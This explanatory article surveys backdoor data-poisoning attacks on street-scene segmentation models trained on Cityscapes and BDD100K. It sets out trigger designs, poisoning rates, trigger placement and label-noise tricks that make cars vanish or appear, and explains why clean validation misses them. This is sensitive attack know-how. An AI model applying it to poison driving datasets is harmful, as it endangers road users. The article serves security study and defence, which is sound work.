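# Backdoor threats to autonomous-driving vision models trained on street-scene datasets such as Cityscapes

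## Street-scene models and how poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. For a driving vision model, the input is an image of the street, and the trigger can be a printed pattern, an everyday object or a condition of the scene. Without the trigger, the model labels roads, cars and pedestrians about as well as any other model of its type. When the trigger appears, the model makes a mistake that the attacker chose, such as labelling cars as road.

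Driving models learn from large collections of hand-labelled street images. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering some of those images and labels, which are then called poisoned data. Researchers described the first attack of this kind on an image model in 2017, using stop signs. In 2021 other researchers applied it to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Later experiments on street scenes rely heavily on the public datasets Cityscapes and BDD100K.

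### What a segmentation model does and how it learns

A segmentation model takes a grid of colour values and returns a label map, a grid of the same height and width in which every cell holds one class. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation in two steps. For each pixel, the model first computes a probability for every class, so a model with 19 classes produces 19 numbers per pixel. It then picks the class with the highest probability.

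Some of these classes are object classes, meaning countable things such as cars and people. The rest are stuff classes, which cover surfaces and regions such as road, sidewalk and sky (some papers call these "background"). Plain semantic segmentation does not separate neighbouring objects of the same class, so two cars parked bumper to bumper form a single patch of car pixels. In a driving system, the perception and planning software uses the label map to find drivable surface and obstacles, so a car labelled as road appears on the map as free space.

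The model learns from pairs: an image $x_i$ and a label map $y_i$ that a person drew for it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to make the average loss over all $N$ pairs as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for the image, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large wherever the model gives a low probability to the class in the label map. Training doesn't compare the label map with the actual street, so if the map has "road" where a car stands, training moves the parameters towards predicting road there.

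### The two datasets

In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded street scenes in 50 cities, mostly German, with a stereo camera behind a car's windshield. They recorded over several months from spring to fall and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. They then picked 5,000 images for fine labelling, in which annotators trace the outline of everything visible. These images come from 27 of the cities, although later papers often say all 50. The other 23 cities supplied 20,000 more images with only rough outlines. The team did the fine labelling in-house, and labelling and checking took more than an hour and a half per image, or at least 7,500 hours in total.

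The 5,000 fine images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,525 for testing. Each city appears in only one set, so models are tested on cities absent from the training set. The makers withhold the test labels. Annotators labeled 30 classes, but the benchmark uses only 19, excluding the rare ones.

For *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) gathered 100,000 driving videos of 40 seconds each, uploaded by tens of thousands of drivers through the company Nexar. Most come from populous parts of the United States, including New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and they include snow, rain and about as much night as day. The frame at the tenth second of each video has boxes around its objects. Only 10,000 images have pixel labels: 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Yu and colleagues describe these as a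 random sample of the clips. *The Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD110K) Dataset*, a guide by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases, adds that the 10,000 overlap heavily with the 100,000 frames but aren't a strict subset.

An attack result on one dataset is weak evidence about the other. Yu and colleagues found that segmentation models did much worse on the dataset they had not been trained on. Their Cityscapes model made errors even on sky and traffic signs in American footage.

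The poisoning rate is the share of training images that an attacker has altered. Both training sets are small enough that a 5 per cent rate requires altering only about 149 images in Cityscapes and 350 in BDD100K.

### The stop-sign experiment

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images. They asked whether a dishonest firm could deliver a network that passes this test but misbehaves when its input contains a trigger the firm chose.

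BadNets tested a backdoor attack first on handwritten digits and then on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied training images, pasted a small picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto the sign, and labelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained a standard sign detector on the original and altered images together, once for each picture.

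The three detectors misclassified 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs their average accuracy was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a detector trained on clean data. With the bomb as trigger, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop, but it would not have pointed to a backdoor on its own.

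Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a trigger pasted in digitally can carry over to a physical object, but one photograph of one sign is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

Two further findings shaped later work. In one of the sign detectors, the researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, in effect a small trigger detector inside the network. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the last layers of an American sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The retrained detector's accuracy was 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on Swedish signs marked with the trigger.

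The stop sign has since become the standard example. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) uses it to introduce TrojAI, a programme for finding such behaviour in trained models. In the example, the network trains on a few extra stop signs that have yellow squares and are labelled as speed-limit signs, so it learns to classify stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs.

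### One loss over a clean part and an altered part

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack on the training stage that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern. Zhang and colleagues put the segmentation version into a formula. The training set $D$ consists of a clean part $D_c$ and an altered part $D_t$. Each altered pair has an image $x^t$ that shows the trigger and a label map $y^t$ that the attacker has changed. The victim then trains as usual:

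$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x^t,y^t)\in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^t),\,y^t\big)$$

Both sums use the same loss and parameters. The training software processes a single list of labeled images, and only the attacker distinguishes between the two parts. The poisoning rate is $|D_t|/|D|$.

Minimizing the first sum trains the model to label cars as cars, while minimizing the second trains it to label them as road when the trigger is present. These objectives hardly conflict because the trigger is present in one part of the data and, ideally, absent from the other, so a network with enough capacity can satisfy both. Gu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one network performs the normal task, another only detects the trigger, and a switch overrides the first when the second fires. The attacker cannot add parts to the victim's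 network, but training on the mixture pushes a single ordinary network to imitate this arrangement.

What then happens at a single pixel? Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, model the backdoor as a transfer of probability from the victim class, whose pixels the attacker wants mislabelled, to the target class, which the attacker wants them labelled as. If $p$ is the list of class probabilities without the trigger, the list with the trigger is

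$$q = p + \xi\,(e_t - e_v)$$

where $\xi$ is the amount of probability that moves, and $e_t$ and $e_v$ pick out the target and victim entries. The target overtakes the victim once $\xi$ exceeds half the gap between them. Take a pixel with 0.80 for car and 0.15 for road: moving a little more than 0.325 is enough to turn it into road. Brosch and Maag offer this as a description of the dominant effect and do not claim that a poisoned network changes in only this one direction.

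### Changing a label map instead of a label

In image classification, each picture has one label, which the attacker changes, for example from "stop" to "speed limit". In Cityscapes, the label map for a street scene holds about 1.9 million labelled pixels, and the attacker can change any part of it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) were the first to work through what a backdoor means for semantic segmentation, in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*. They started by applying the BadNets method directly, giving every poisoned image the same label map, taken from an unrelated road scene. The attack had a success rate above 96 per cent for a trigger pasted into the image, but it is crude because the trigger makes the model label the whole image as a different street.

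The Hidden Backdoor Attack (HBA) relabels only the pixels of chosen classes. A table of zeros and ones, $A$, defines the new labels, with $A_{ij}=1$ meaning that pixels of true class $i$ receive label $j$. When all labels are correct, the ones in $A$ lie on the diagonal. An attacker can make one class disappear by changing one row. In the main example, "person" pixels were labelled "palm" and all other labels stayed correct. With a pasted trigger, between 78 and 83 per cent of the affected pixels took the false label, and the score on ordinary images did not fall. These tests used ADE20K, a general collection of scenes, so the original results do not show how well HBA works on street-scene models.

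Rewriting labels by region differs from poisoning a classifier in three ways. The false label map varies from image to image, because it follows the outlines of the cars or people present. Most of its labels are still correct, so it looks plausible to a reviewer who only glances at it. And the trigger need not touch the object it affects, because a segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) exploits this by placing the trigger on a wall or on the road, which makes cars elsewhere in the image vanish from the label map.

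Li and colleagues also used an object already in the scene, a wall, as the trigger, and changed only the labels. Success was somewhat lower, at 72 to 76 per cent, but inspecting the image files for pasted patterns would not reveal the attack.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security papers state their assumptions about the attacker as a "threat model". In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the network and may change anything about the training, including setting the parameters by hand. Work on segmentation usually assumes a much weaker attacker. Lan and colleagues assume a third-party data provider who alters part of the dataset but has no control over training. Li and colleagues also assume the attacker has no access to the model's structure or loss. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the general task and can collect similar images to practice the attack on a stand-in model.

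This makes the attacker weaker than the dishonest firm of 2017, but the attacker still has to control labels as well as images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dirty-label" setting. In "clean-label" attacks, the labels stay plausible and only the images change. NIST considers the clean-label setting more realistic, though it typically takes more poisoned samples. A supplier who delivers finished label maps controls the labels, while a driver who uploads dashcam footage for others to annotate does not. The experiments don't show which of the two is closer to real supply chains.

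The other assumption is that an attacker needs to alter only a small share of the training data. Li and colleagues altered nearly 20 per cent of their training set for the person-to-palm attack. The simplest attack that Lan and colleagues tested on Cityscapes also needed 20 per cent, or 595 images, to exceed a 90 per cent success rate, while a refined version needed 5 per cent. Hundreds of falsified label maps would be hard to slip past a team that spends an hour and a half on each image, but much easier to hide in a bulk delivery that nobody reviews by hand.

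The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the camera later. Zhang and colleagues suggest a printed sticker on a parked car or the road surface, which requires no contact with the victim's vehicle.

### Adversarial examples and honest mistakes

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has modified, often invisibly, so that a model gets them wrong. An adversarial example needs no tampering with training, because the attacker searches for a weakness the model already has. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs, whereas a backdoor is put there by the attacker. An attacker who exploits a bug must use whatever pattern the search finds, while one who plants a backdoor picks the trigger first and can choose something that looks ordinary on a street. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples were eliminated,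 since neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat it accordingly.

Cordts and colleagues had 30 Cityscapes images labelled twice by different people. The two versions agreed on 96 per cent of all pixels, or 98 per cent excluding those that either annotator had marked as unclear. Even the higher figure leaves roughly 38,000 disputed pixels per image, more than a distant car occupies, so the number of wrong pixels alone cannot distinguish a poisoned dataset from a clean one. Poisoned labels differ in their pattern, because they consistently change one particular class to another when the trigger is present. Ordinary labelling errors would not be expected to coincide with a trigger such as a sticker. Brosch and Maag make a similar point about model outputs, where natural mistakes typically spread probability in many directions while a backdoor systematically shifts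 it in one.

NIST also distinguishes backdoors from poisoning that aims to ruin a model altogether. Such poisoning is usually noticeable because it sharply lowers accuracy and similar scores, while a backdoor barely changes them.

### The scores, and why clean validation misses the fault

The standard score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it divides the number of pixels that the model and the label map both give to that class by the number that at least one of them gives to it:

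$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Over the whole test set, $TP$ is the number of pixels in the class that the model labels correctly, $FP$ is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and $FN$ is the number it misses. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 car pixels, and the model labels 9,000 of them correctly but also labels 500 road pixels as car. The IoU for cars is then 9,000 / (9,000 + 500 + 1,000), or about 86 per cent. The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average IoU over all classes.

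Studies of segmentation backdoors report three numbers, following definitions that Lan and colleagues set out:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of victim-class pixels that the model labels as the target class when the trigger is present. If the images contain 10,000 car pixels and the model labels 9,200 of them as road, the ASR is 92 per cent. Should another 300 come out as building, those are errors too, but they do not count towards the ASR.
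- Poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) is the mIoU on the same triggered images with the victim pixels left out. It shows whether the rest of the scene survives.
- Clean benign accuracy (CBA) is the backdoored model's mIoU on ordinary images without a trigger.

A successful attack combines a high ASR with a PBA and CBA close to those of a clean model. All three metrics have weaknesses that matter when comparing studies, but they are good enough to show the basic problem. The table gives results for car-to-road attacks by Lan and colleagues, who used the DeepLabV3 model on Cityscapes, and by Zhang and colleagues, who used the ConvNeXt-T model on BDD100K.

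| Model and training data | mIoU on ordinary images | PBA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, clean data | 73.56% | 71.43% | 0.13% |
| Lan and colleagues, 20% poisoned | 73.19% | 71.19% | 93.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues, clean data | 63.21% | not given | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues, poisoned | 63.10% | 62.83% | 94.28% |

A clean model shown the same trigger almost never mistakes a car for road (0.13 per cent, first row), so the 93 per cent comes from training rather than from the trigger alone.

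A developer who has bought the poisoned data and trained a model on it sees a validation mIoU of 73.19 per cent. The clean model would have reached 73.56, but the developer has no clean model to compare with, and the gap of 0.37 points is small compared with ordinary variation. When Cordts and colleagues tested one model on different parts of the Cityscapes test set, its score changed by up to 1.5 points with the location and size of the city, and it scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole set.

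More clean validation images would not reveal the backdoor, because they only measure how the model behaves without the trigger. A model can be perfect on clean images and fail almost completely on images that contain the trigger. To catch the fault by testing, the developer would have to show the model the right trigger, which only the attacker knows. Backdoors are a distinct safety problem because a test drive or benchmark estimates how often a system fails under the conditions it samples, whereas an attacker decides when the trigger appears.

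The check is even weaker if the developer takes the validation set from the same delivered data as the training set. Some validation images then carry both the trigger and the false labels, so predicting "road" for those cars counts as correct.

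## Laboratory experiments with triggers on Cityscapes

Between 2021 and 2025, researchers published four main designs for backdoors in segmentation models. The designs differ mostly in what the trigger is and where it sits. HBA uses a line at the edge of the image or a class already in the scene. The Object-Free Backdoor Attack (OFBA) puts a pattern on the object the attacker wants to hide. The Influencer Backdoor Attack (IBA), by Lan and colleagues, puts a small picture elsewhere in the street. ConSeg uses an ordinary object such as a motorcycle.

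In all these experiments, the researchers add the trigger by editing image files, so it always appears sharp and unobstructed. A high attack success rate (ASR) shows that the model has learned the backdoor, but a printed sign on a real street may activate it less often.

### A line at the border

HBA's best-known trigger is a black line in the same place at the border of every image. Li and colleagues tested it on ADE20K with two attacks. The first relabelled every class as "wall" in 10 per cent of the training images, and more than 99 per cent of the pixels took the false label. The second, which relabelled "person" as "palm", reached only 78 to 83 per cent, although it used nearly twice as many poisoned images. Relabelling one class while keeping the rest of the label map correct is evidently harder than corrupting the whole map.

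A natural object made a weaker trigger than the line. In the relabel-everything test, walls gave success rates of only 51 to 72 per cent, and mIoU on ordinary images fell by more than three points, compared with less than one point for the line. Li and colleagues suggest that natural objects are harder for networks to memorise. Unlike the line, which is always the same, a wall looks different in every photograph.

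HBA's line trigger did much worse on street scenes. Lan and colleagues added a line to the top of 5 per cent of the Cityscapes training images (about 149) and trained DeepLabV3 to label cars as road. The ASR was 35.36 per cent, against 62.13 per cent for the simplest version of their own attack. On BDD100K, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of only 18 per cent for HBA. Both teams were promoting rival attacks, and Lan and colleagues doubted that a fair comparison was possible. Still, both results are low, and a survey by Abbasi and colleagues also lists low success rates as a weakness of HBA.

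### A pattern on the object itself

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation*, moved the trigger onto the attacked object itself. Their attack, OFBA, uses a faint checkerboard that lies entirely within the object's outline. In the poisoned images, that object is labeled as the target class. The attacked class and the checkerboard's position vary from image to image, but the target class stays fixed.

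The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose a victim class when poisoning the data. The model should later assign the target label to any object that carries the pattern, whether it is a van or a pedestrian. However, the attacker has to get the pattern onto that particular object.

Two later teams ran OFBA on Cityscapes with 10 per cent of the training images poisoned and got nearly the same result. Lan and colleagues measured an ASR of 60.08 per cent on DeepLabV3, and Brosch and Maag measured 60.83 per cent on its successor, DeepLabV3+. Zhang and colleagues got 79 per cent on BDD100K. Lan and colleagues compared their OFBA figure with IBA results obtained at half the poisoning rate, so their table understates IBA's lead.

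The attack success rate may also understate OFBA's effectiveness. If the checkerboard hides only the car it sits on, every other car in the frame counts as a failed attack.

### Why a distant pattern can change the label of a car

A trigger such as a line at the top of the image or a picture on a wall can hide a car without touching it, because segmentation models use a wide area of the image to classify each pixel. They need this context because a small patch of dark grey could belong to a car door, a road or a shadow, and only the surroundings show which.

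DeepLabV3 does this with filters that have gaps in them, as Abbasi, Gong and colleagues explain in *ConSeg* (2025). An ordinary filter computes a new value for each position from a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring values. DeepLabV3 spreads the same nine weights over a larger area:

$$y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r\cdot k]\,w[k]$$

Here $x$ is a grid of features that earlier layers computed from the image, $w[k]$ are the filter's weights, and $r$ is the spacing between the positions that the filter reads. The filter spans $2r+1$ cells in height and width, which is 3 cells when $r=1$ and 25 when $r=12$, but it has nine weights in both cases. Each cell summarises a block of image pixels, so 25 cells can span hundreds of pixels. DeepLabV3 applies several spacings side by side and joins the results, so it captures both fine detail and context from much of the street.

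Other models get context differently. PSPNet averages features over regions as large as the whole image. SegFormer is a transformer, a network in which each position can draw on information from across the image.

A car labelled "car" in a clean image can look the same as one labelled "road" in a poisoned image. Only the small picture elsewhere in the scene distinguishes the two cases, so poisoned training makes the car's label depend on that picture. The wide filters make this possible by linking the picture to the car.

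If this account is right, a trigger should work better near the car than far from it, and distant triggers should work better on models that rely more on the whole scene. The experiments on IBA provide evidence about both predictions.

### IBA and its two variants

Lan and colleagues presented the Influencer Backdoor Attack (IBA) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They wanted a trigger that someone could print and put up in a street, so they chose a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty, never placed it on the victim and, in the baseline attack, varied its position at random. The picture covers less than 1 per cent of the area of the edited Cityscapes images. In an outdoor test, a printed copy had an attack success rate of 60 to 64 per cent.

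The baseline attack places the trigger picture on an object other than a car, such as the sidewalk, and relabels every car in the image as road. Lan and colleagues then tried two ways to strengthen the link between the picture and the cars.

Nearest Neighbor Injection (NNI) places the trigger picture right beside a car in the training images. The filters that classify the car's pixels can then easily detect the trigger, so the model learns the backdoor from fewer examples.

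Pixel Random Labeling (PRL) adds noise to the labels without moving the trigger picture. Besides relabeling cars as road, it gives scattered pixels elsewhere a random label from the classes present in the same image.

Lan and colleagues argue that random labels help an attack by forcing the model to use more context. A pixel's appearance doesn't help predict a random label, so the best guess depends on which classes the image contains. To make that guess, the model needs information at every pixel about the whole scene, including the trigger.

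A comparison of four kinds of label noise partly supports this argument. Giving the scattered pixels one fixed class, or no label at all, made the attack weaker. Labels drawn from the same image raised the ASR steadily, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only when the noise became very heavy. However, labels drawn from the whole dataset also raised the ASR once there were enough of them, which the argument gives less reason to expect. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi and colleagues object that nobody has explained why PRL works. That is too strong, but Lan and colleagues didn't directly measure how far the trigger's influence spreads inside the network.

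PRL also leaves traces, because it changes nearly a tenth of the labels in each poisoned image and the changes appear as isolated specks. That is more than twice the 4 per cent on which human annotators of Cityscapes disagreed, and annotators trace outlines, which doesn't produce specks. Opening one of these label maps, or counting isolated pixels with a script, should reveal the problem.

### How many images the attacker must alter

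The table shows the results for DeepLabV3 trained on the 2,975 Cityscapes images, with cars as the victim class and road as the target class.

| Poisoning rate | Images altered | ASR, baseline | ASR, NNI | ASR, PRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 1% | about 30 | 27.65% | 54.89% | 66.89% |
| 3% | about 89 | 43.24% | 65.72% | 85.32% |
| 5% | about 149 | 62.13% | 82.45% | 92.46% |
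| 10% | about 298 | 72.31% | 87.06% | 95.14% |
| 15% | about 446 | 82.33% | 94.57% | 96.12% |
| 20% | 595 | 93.04% | 95.46% | 96.75% |

With PRL, about 30 altered images were enough to make the model label two thirds of all car pixels as road. The baseline needed between 149 and 298 images to do as well. Most of PRL's gain comes from the first 149 images, and increasing the number to 595 adds only about four points. For all the poisoned models in the table, the mIoU on ordinary images stays between 72.5 and 73.4 per cent, only slightly below the clean model's.

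A reviewer who checked a random 100 of the 2,975 delivered label maps by hand would have slightly more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 30 poisoned ones. If 298 were poisoned, the reviewer would expect to open about ten of them. A label map that labels every car as road is easy to recognise next to its photograph, so even a modest spot check should expose the attack at the higher poisoning rates.

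The results also depended on the model. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the baseline reached 68.91 per cent on PSPNet and 90.47 per cent on SegFormer. Lan and colleagues attributed SegFormer's greater vulnerability to the wider context that a transformer uses.

The choice of picture made little difference, though at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent an apple and a conference logo did slightly better than Hello Kitty. Size mattered much more when Lan and colleagues varied it at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. A picture about half the standard width cut the baseline's ASR to 14 per cent, and anything smaller failed almost completely. Pictures nearly twice the standard width raised the ASR above 90 per cent but lowered the mIoU on ordinary images to between 68 and 69 per cent. An attacker who wants the model to pass its normal tests therefore can't simply make the trigger bigger.

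### How close the trigger must be to the car

Lan and colleagues also measured how the ASR changes with the picture's distance from the car in the test images, which are 1,024 pixels wide. This distance runs from the centre of the picture to the nearest car pixel. The table gives the results for DeepLabV3 with 5 per cent of the training images poisoned.

| Distance from trigger to car | Baseline | NNI | PRL |
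|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 pixels | 62.13% | 82.45% | 92.46% |
| 60–90 pixels | 62.14% | 57.41% | 91.34% |
| 90–120 pixels | 61.14% | 50.14% | 91.10% |
| 120–150 pixels | 54.74% | 45.62% | 90.75% |

NNI loses almost half its effect over this range and falls below the baseline once the picture is more than 60 pixels away. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the drop is steeper, from 54.89 to 9.44 per cent. PRL loses less than two points in both cases.

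Lan and colleagues conclude that a model is harder to mislead when the trigger is farther from the victim. The baseline column supports this only weakly, since its ASR hardly changes until the last band. The similarity between test and training positions seems to matter more. NNI always trains with the picture beside the car and fails when it is elsewhere, while the baseline, trained with the picture in many different places, still works in most of them.

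The results of combining NNI with PRL support the same conclusion. With the picture close to the car, the combination reached 94.18 per cent, slightly more than PRL alone. In the farthest band it reached only 46.28 per cent, about as low as NNI. Lan and colleagues suspect that a model learns the link to a nearby trigger first and then stops using information from farther away.

The results better support the prediction about whole-scene context. PRL makes distant triggers far more effective without changing the trigger itself. It even helps HBA's line, which sits at the top of the image, far from most cars, raising its ASR on Cityscapes from 35.36 to 56.23 per cent.

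The farthest band in this test ends at 150 pixels, about a seventh of the image's width, so the results don't cover a sign on the opposite side of a wide street. At poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 15 per cent, the IBA scores in the earlier table are identical to those Lan and colleagues report for the nearest band in their main distance test. Those scores therefore seem to apply to a trigger close to a car, and the ones for the baseline and NNI are probably too high for a trigger in an arbitrary place.

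Putting the trigger on the car does not consistently make the attack more successful. When Lan and colleagues allowed their trigger picture to cover car pixels, the baseline's ASR at a 5 per cent poisoning rate barely changed, at 61.81 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the trigger in their BADSEG attack from its usual position at the centre of the car to elsewhere in the scene, the ASR for labelling cars as road on BDD100K fell from 94 to 70 per cent.

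### A motorcycle as the trigger

A motorcycle in a street doesn't stand out the way a cartoon cat on a wall does. ConSeg returns to HBA's idea of a natural trigger and tries to remove its weakness. Abbasi and colleagues cut a motorcycle out of one dataset image and paste it into others, together with its correct label. They then give the victim class in these images the target label, as in the other attacks.

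The new element is context. Abbasi and colleagues noticed that a backdoor works better when the victim and target classes often appear together. Models learn which classes belong together, and labelling a rider-shaped patch as road conflicts with what they have learned. ConSeg therefore relabels a few pixels inside the victim's outline as classes that usually accompany the target. For road, these include sidewalk, car and person, so the false road has some of the neighbours that a real road would have.

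Results for IBA fit the observation about related classes. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, the baseline attack at a 15 per cent poisoning rate made the model label 91.68 per cent of building pixels as sky, which borders buildings in most street scenes, but only 64.01 per cent of rider pixels as road.

The main Cityscapes experiment in *ConSeg* used riders as the victim class and road as the target class, with 10 per cent of the training images poisoned. Across six combinations of model and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), the ASR ranged from 94.54 to 99.77 per cent. Abbasi and colleagues also ran HBA and IBA in the same setting. HBA, with a natural trigger, ranged from 73.70 to 95.74 per cent, and IBA from 93.83 to 100 per cent. On average across the six combinations, ConSeg's ASR was 14 points higher than HBA's and level with IBA's. On BDD100K, where the attack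 made models label people as sidewalk, ConSeg averaged about 98 per cent and IBA about 88.

The ASR stayed at about 94 per cent when the researchers trained on one motorcycle and tested with others, including some from BDD100K. It was between 89 and 96 per cent when they moved the motorcycle onto road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or buildings. Tests with the motorcycle far from its training position gave similar scores, but at one of those distances only two test images qualified.

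The very high scores should be treated with caution. Abbasi and colleagues shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels, and the ConSeg models reached an mIoU of only 37 to 46 per cent on ordinary images, against about 73 per cent for the models used with IBA. Small images and weak models may make any backdoor easier to plant, as IBA's results suggest. IBA turned at least 94 per cent of rider pixels into road in these tests, but only 64 per cent in the baseline experiment by Lan and colleagues, who had poisoned more of the data. The *ConSeg* study also doesn't report how often a clean model labels riders as road, or how accurately a backdoored model labels the rest of the scene when the trigger is present.

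Natural triggers such as motorcycles also appear in ordinary Cityscapes images, often with riders on them. If any motorcycle can set off the backdoor, some riders should vanish from the model's output without the attacker doing anything. A developer might notice, although a loss confined to riders beside motorcycles could barely change the mIoU. If real motorcycles don't set off the backdoor, the model must have learned to respond to some feature of the pasted ones that a real object in the street would lack. Li and colleagues avoided mixed training signals of this kind by poisoning every image that contained both a wall and a person.

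Abbasi and colleagues also criticise IBA for hiding only the object nearest to the trigger, and illustrate this with an image of several people. This seems unlikely to be true in general on Cityscapes, where PRL made the model label 95 per cent of all car pixels as road.

### What happened when others repeated the attacks

Apart from ConSeg, these designs date from 2023 or earlier, and their inventors tested them on the models of that time. In 2026, Brosch and Maag repeated several of the attacks on Cityscapes while testing a defence. In every test they used cars as the victim class, road as the target class and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, so their results are easier to compare with one another than the original results are.

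| Attack | ASR, DeepLabV3+ | ASR, SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| IBA with NNI | 88.56% | 26.43% |
| IBA with PRL | 97.41% | 28.71% |
| ConSeg | 86.23% | 89.15% |
| OFBA | 60.83% | 45.32% |

On DeepLabV3+, both versions of IBA come within about two points of what Lan and colleagues reported for DeepLabV3, which is good evidence that the original effect is real. The SegFormer results conflict with those of Lan and colleagues, who measured 95.88 per cent for NNI and 97.89 per cent for PRL at the same poisoning rate. They used the smallest version of SegFormer and Brosch and Maag used the largest, but neither study tested whether size explains the difference. Either way, the idea that transformers are easier to backdoor because they use more context no longer looks well supported.

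ConSeg worked well on both models, although they were much stronger than those in the original study and the victim class was different. Its scores are lower than the original 95 to 100 per cent, but a natural object can clearly serve as an effective trigger on Cityscapes.

The backdoored models were also easier to notice than the earlier experiments had suggested, because they performed worse on ordinary images. Brosch and Maag tested eight attacks, including four versions of BADSEG. On ordinary images, DeepLabV3+ scored an average mIoU of 73.28 per cent across the eight attacks and about 63 per cent in the worst case, compared with 78.74 per cent for a clean model. A developer who knew what to expect from DeepLabV3+ might well investigate a loss of 15 points.

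Brosch and Maag also tried the four attacks in the table and one version of BADSEG on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. All five failed on both models, which labelled only 2 to 5 per cent of car pixels as road. Li and colleagues had succeeded on ADE20K in 2021 with a different pair of classes and about twice the poisoning rate.

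## What the backdoored model gets wrong: vanished, swapped and invented objects

Most of the attacks so far make something disappear, usually a car that turns into road. Other errors in the label map can create different dangers for a vehicle, such as braking for a car that doesn't exist rather than hitting a real one. Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of errors with their attack framework, BADSEG. They sort errors into four kinds, according to whether the victim and the target are object classes or stuff classes.

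### Four kinds of error

An object-to-stuff error hides a solid object. If a sticker on a parked car makes the model label the car as road, an approaching vehicle may drive into it.

In an object-to-object error, such as car to person, the obstacle stays on the map with the wrong label. This matters if the software uses the label to predict movement. Pedestrians are slow and can turn suddenly, while cars are fast and mostly keep to their lane. A vehicle that mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian could misjudge how soon the car will arrive, or brake for a person who isn't there. These consequences are harder to foresee than those of a vanished car.

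In a stuff-to-object error, the model labels background as an object. If it labels empty road as a car, for example, the vehicle may brake hard. Engineers call this phantom braking, and the main danger is being hit from behind.

The fourth kind, stuff to stuff, changes where the model places the boundaries of the street. If the model labels the sidewalk as road, the sidewalk looks drivable, and a planned path could leave the roadway.

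Stuff-to-stuff errors can include some that a driver would describe as a vanished object. Zhang and colleagues count poles, traffic signs and traffic lights as stuff, so labelling a traffic light as building would fall into this category. Their experiments on this kind of error only relabel sidewalk as road.

These hazards arise only if the vehicle acts on the false labels. *AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025) describes segmentation as support for planning a path, locating the lane and avoiding obstacles, and associates braking and steering more with object detection, which draws boxes around individual objects. A separate detector might therefore still find a car missing from the label map. But detectors can be backdoored too. Abbasi and colleagues' survey lists backdoors that make objects disappear from a detector's output and others that add objects that aren't there.

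Zhang and colleagues say their categories have been largely overlooked because earlier work concentrated on turning objects into stuff. That is mostly fair, although Lan and colleagues had already made a model label buildings as sky.

### How often the four attacks succeed

BADSEG picks its trigger by an automatic search on a substitute model. Zhang and colleagues pasted the chosen triggers into BDD100K images and trained PSPNet, DeepLabV3 and ConvNeXt-T (a more recent convolutional network) on the poisoned data. Brosch and Maag later ran the four attacks on Cityscapes with the same pairs of classes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in each case.

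| Error | ConvNeXt-T, BDD100K | PSPNet, BDD100K | DeepLabV3, BDD100K | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 93.52% | 90.88% | 93.71% | 97.03% | 86.24% |
| Car to road | 94.28% | 93.30% | 90.98% | 95.49% | 87.39% |
| Road to car | 98.35% | 97.81% | 95.92% | 96.87% | 94.11% |
| Sidewalk to road | 93.15% | 93.16% | 90.52% | 96.82% | 95.46% |

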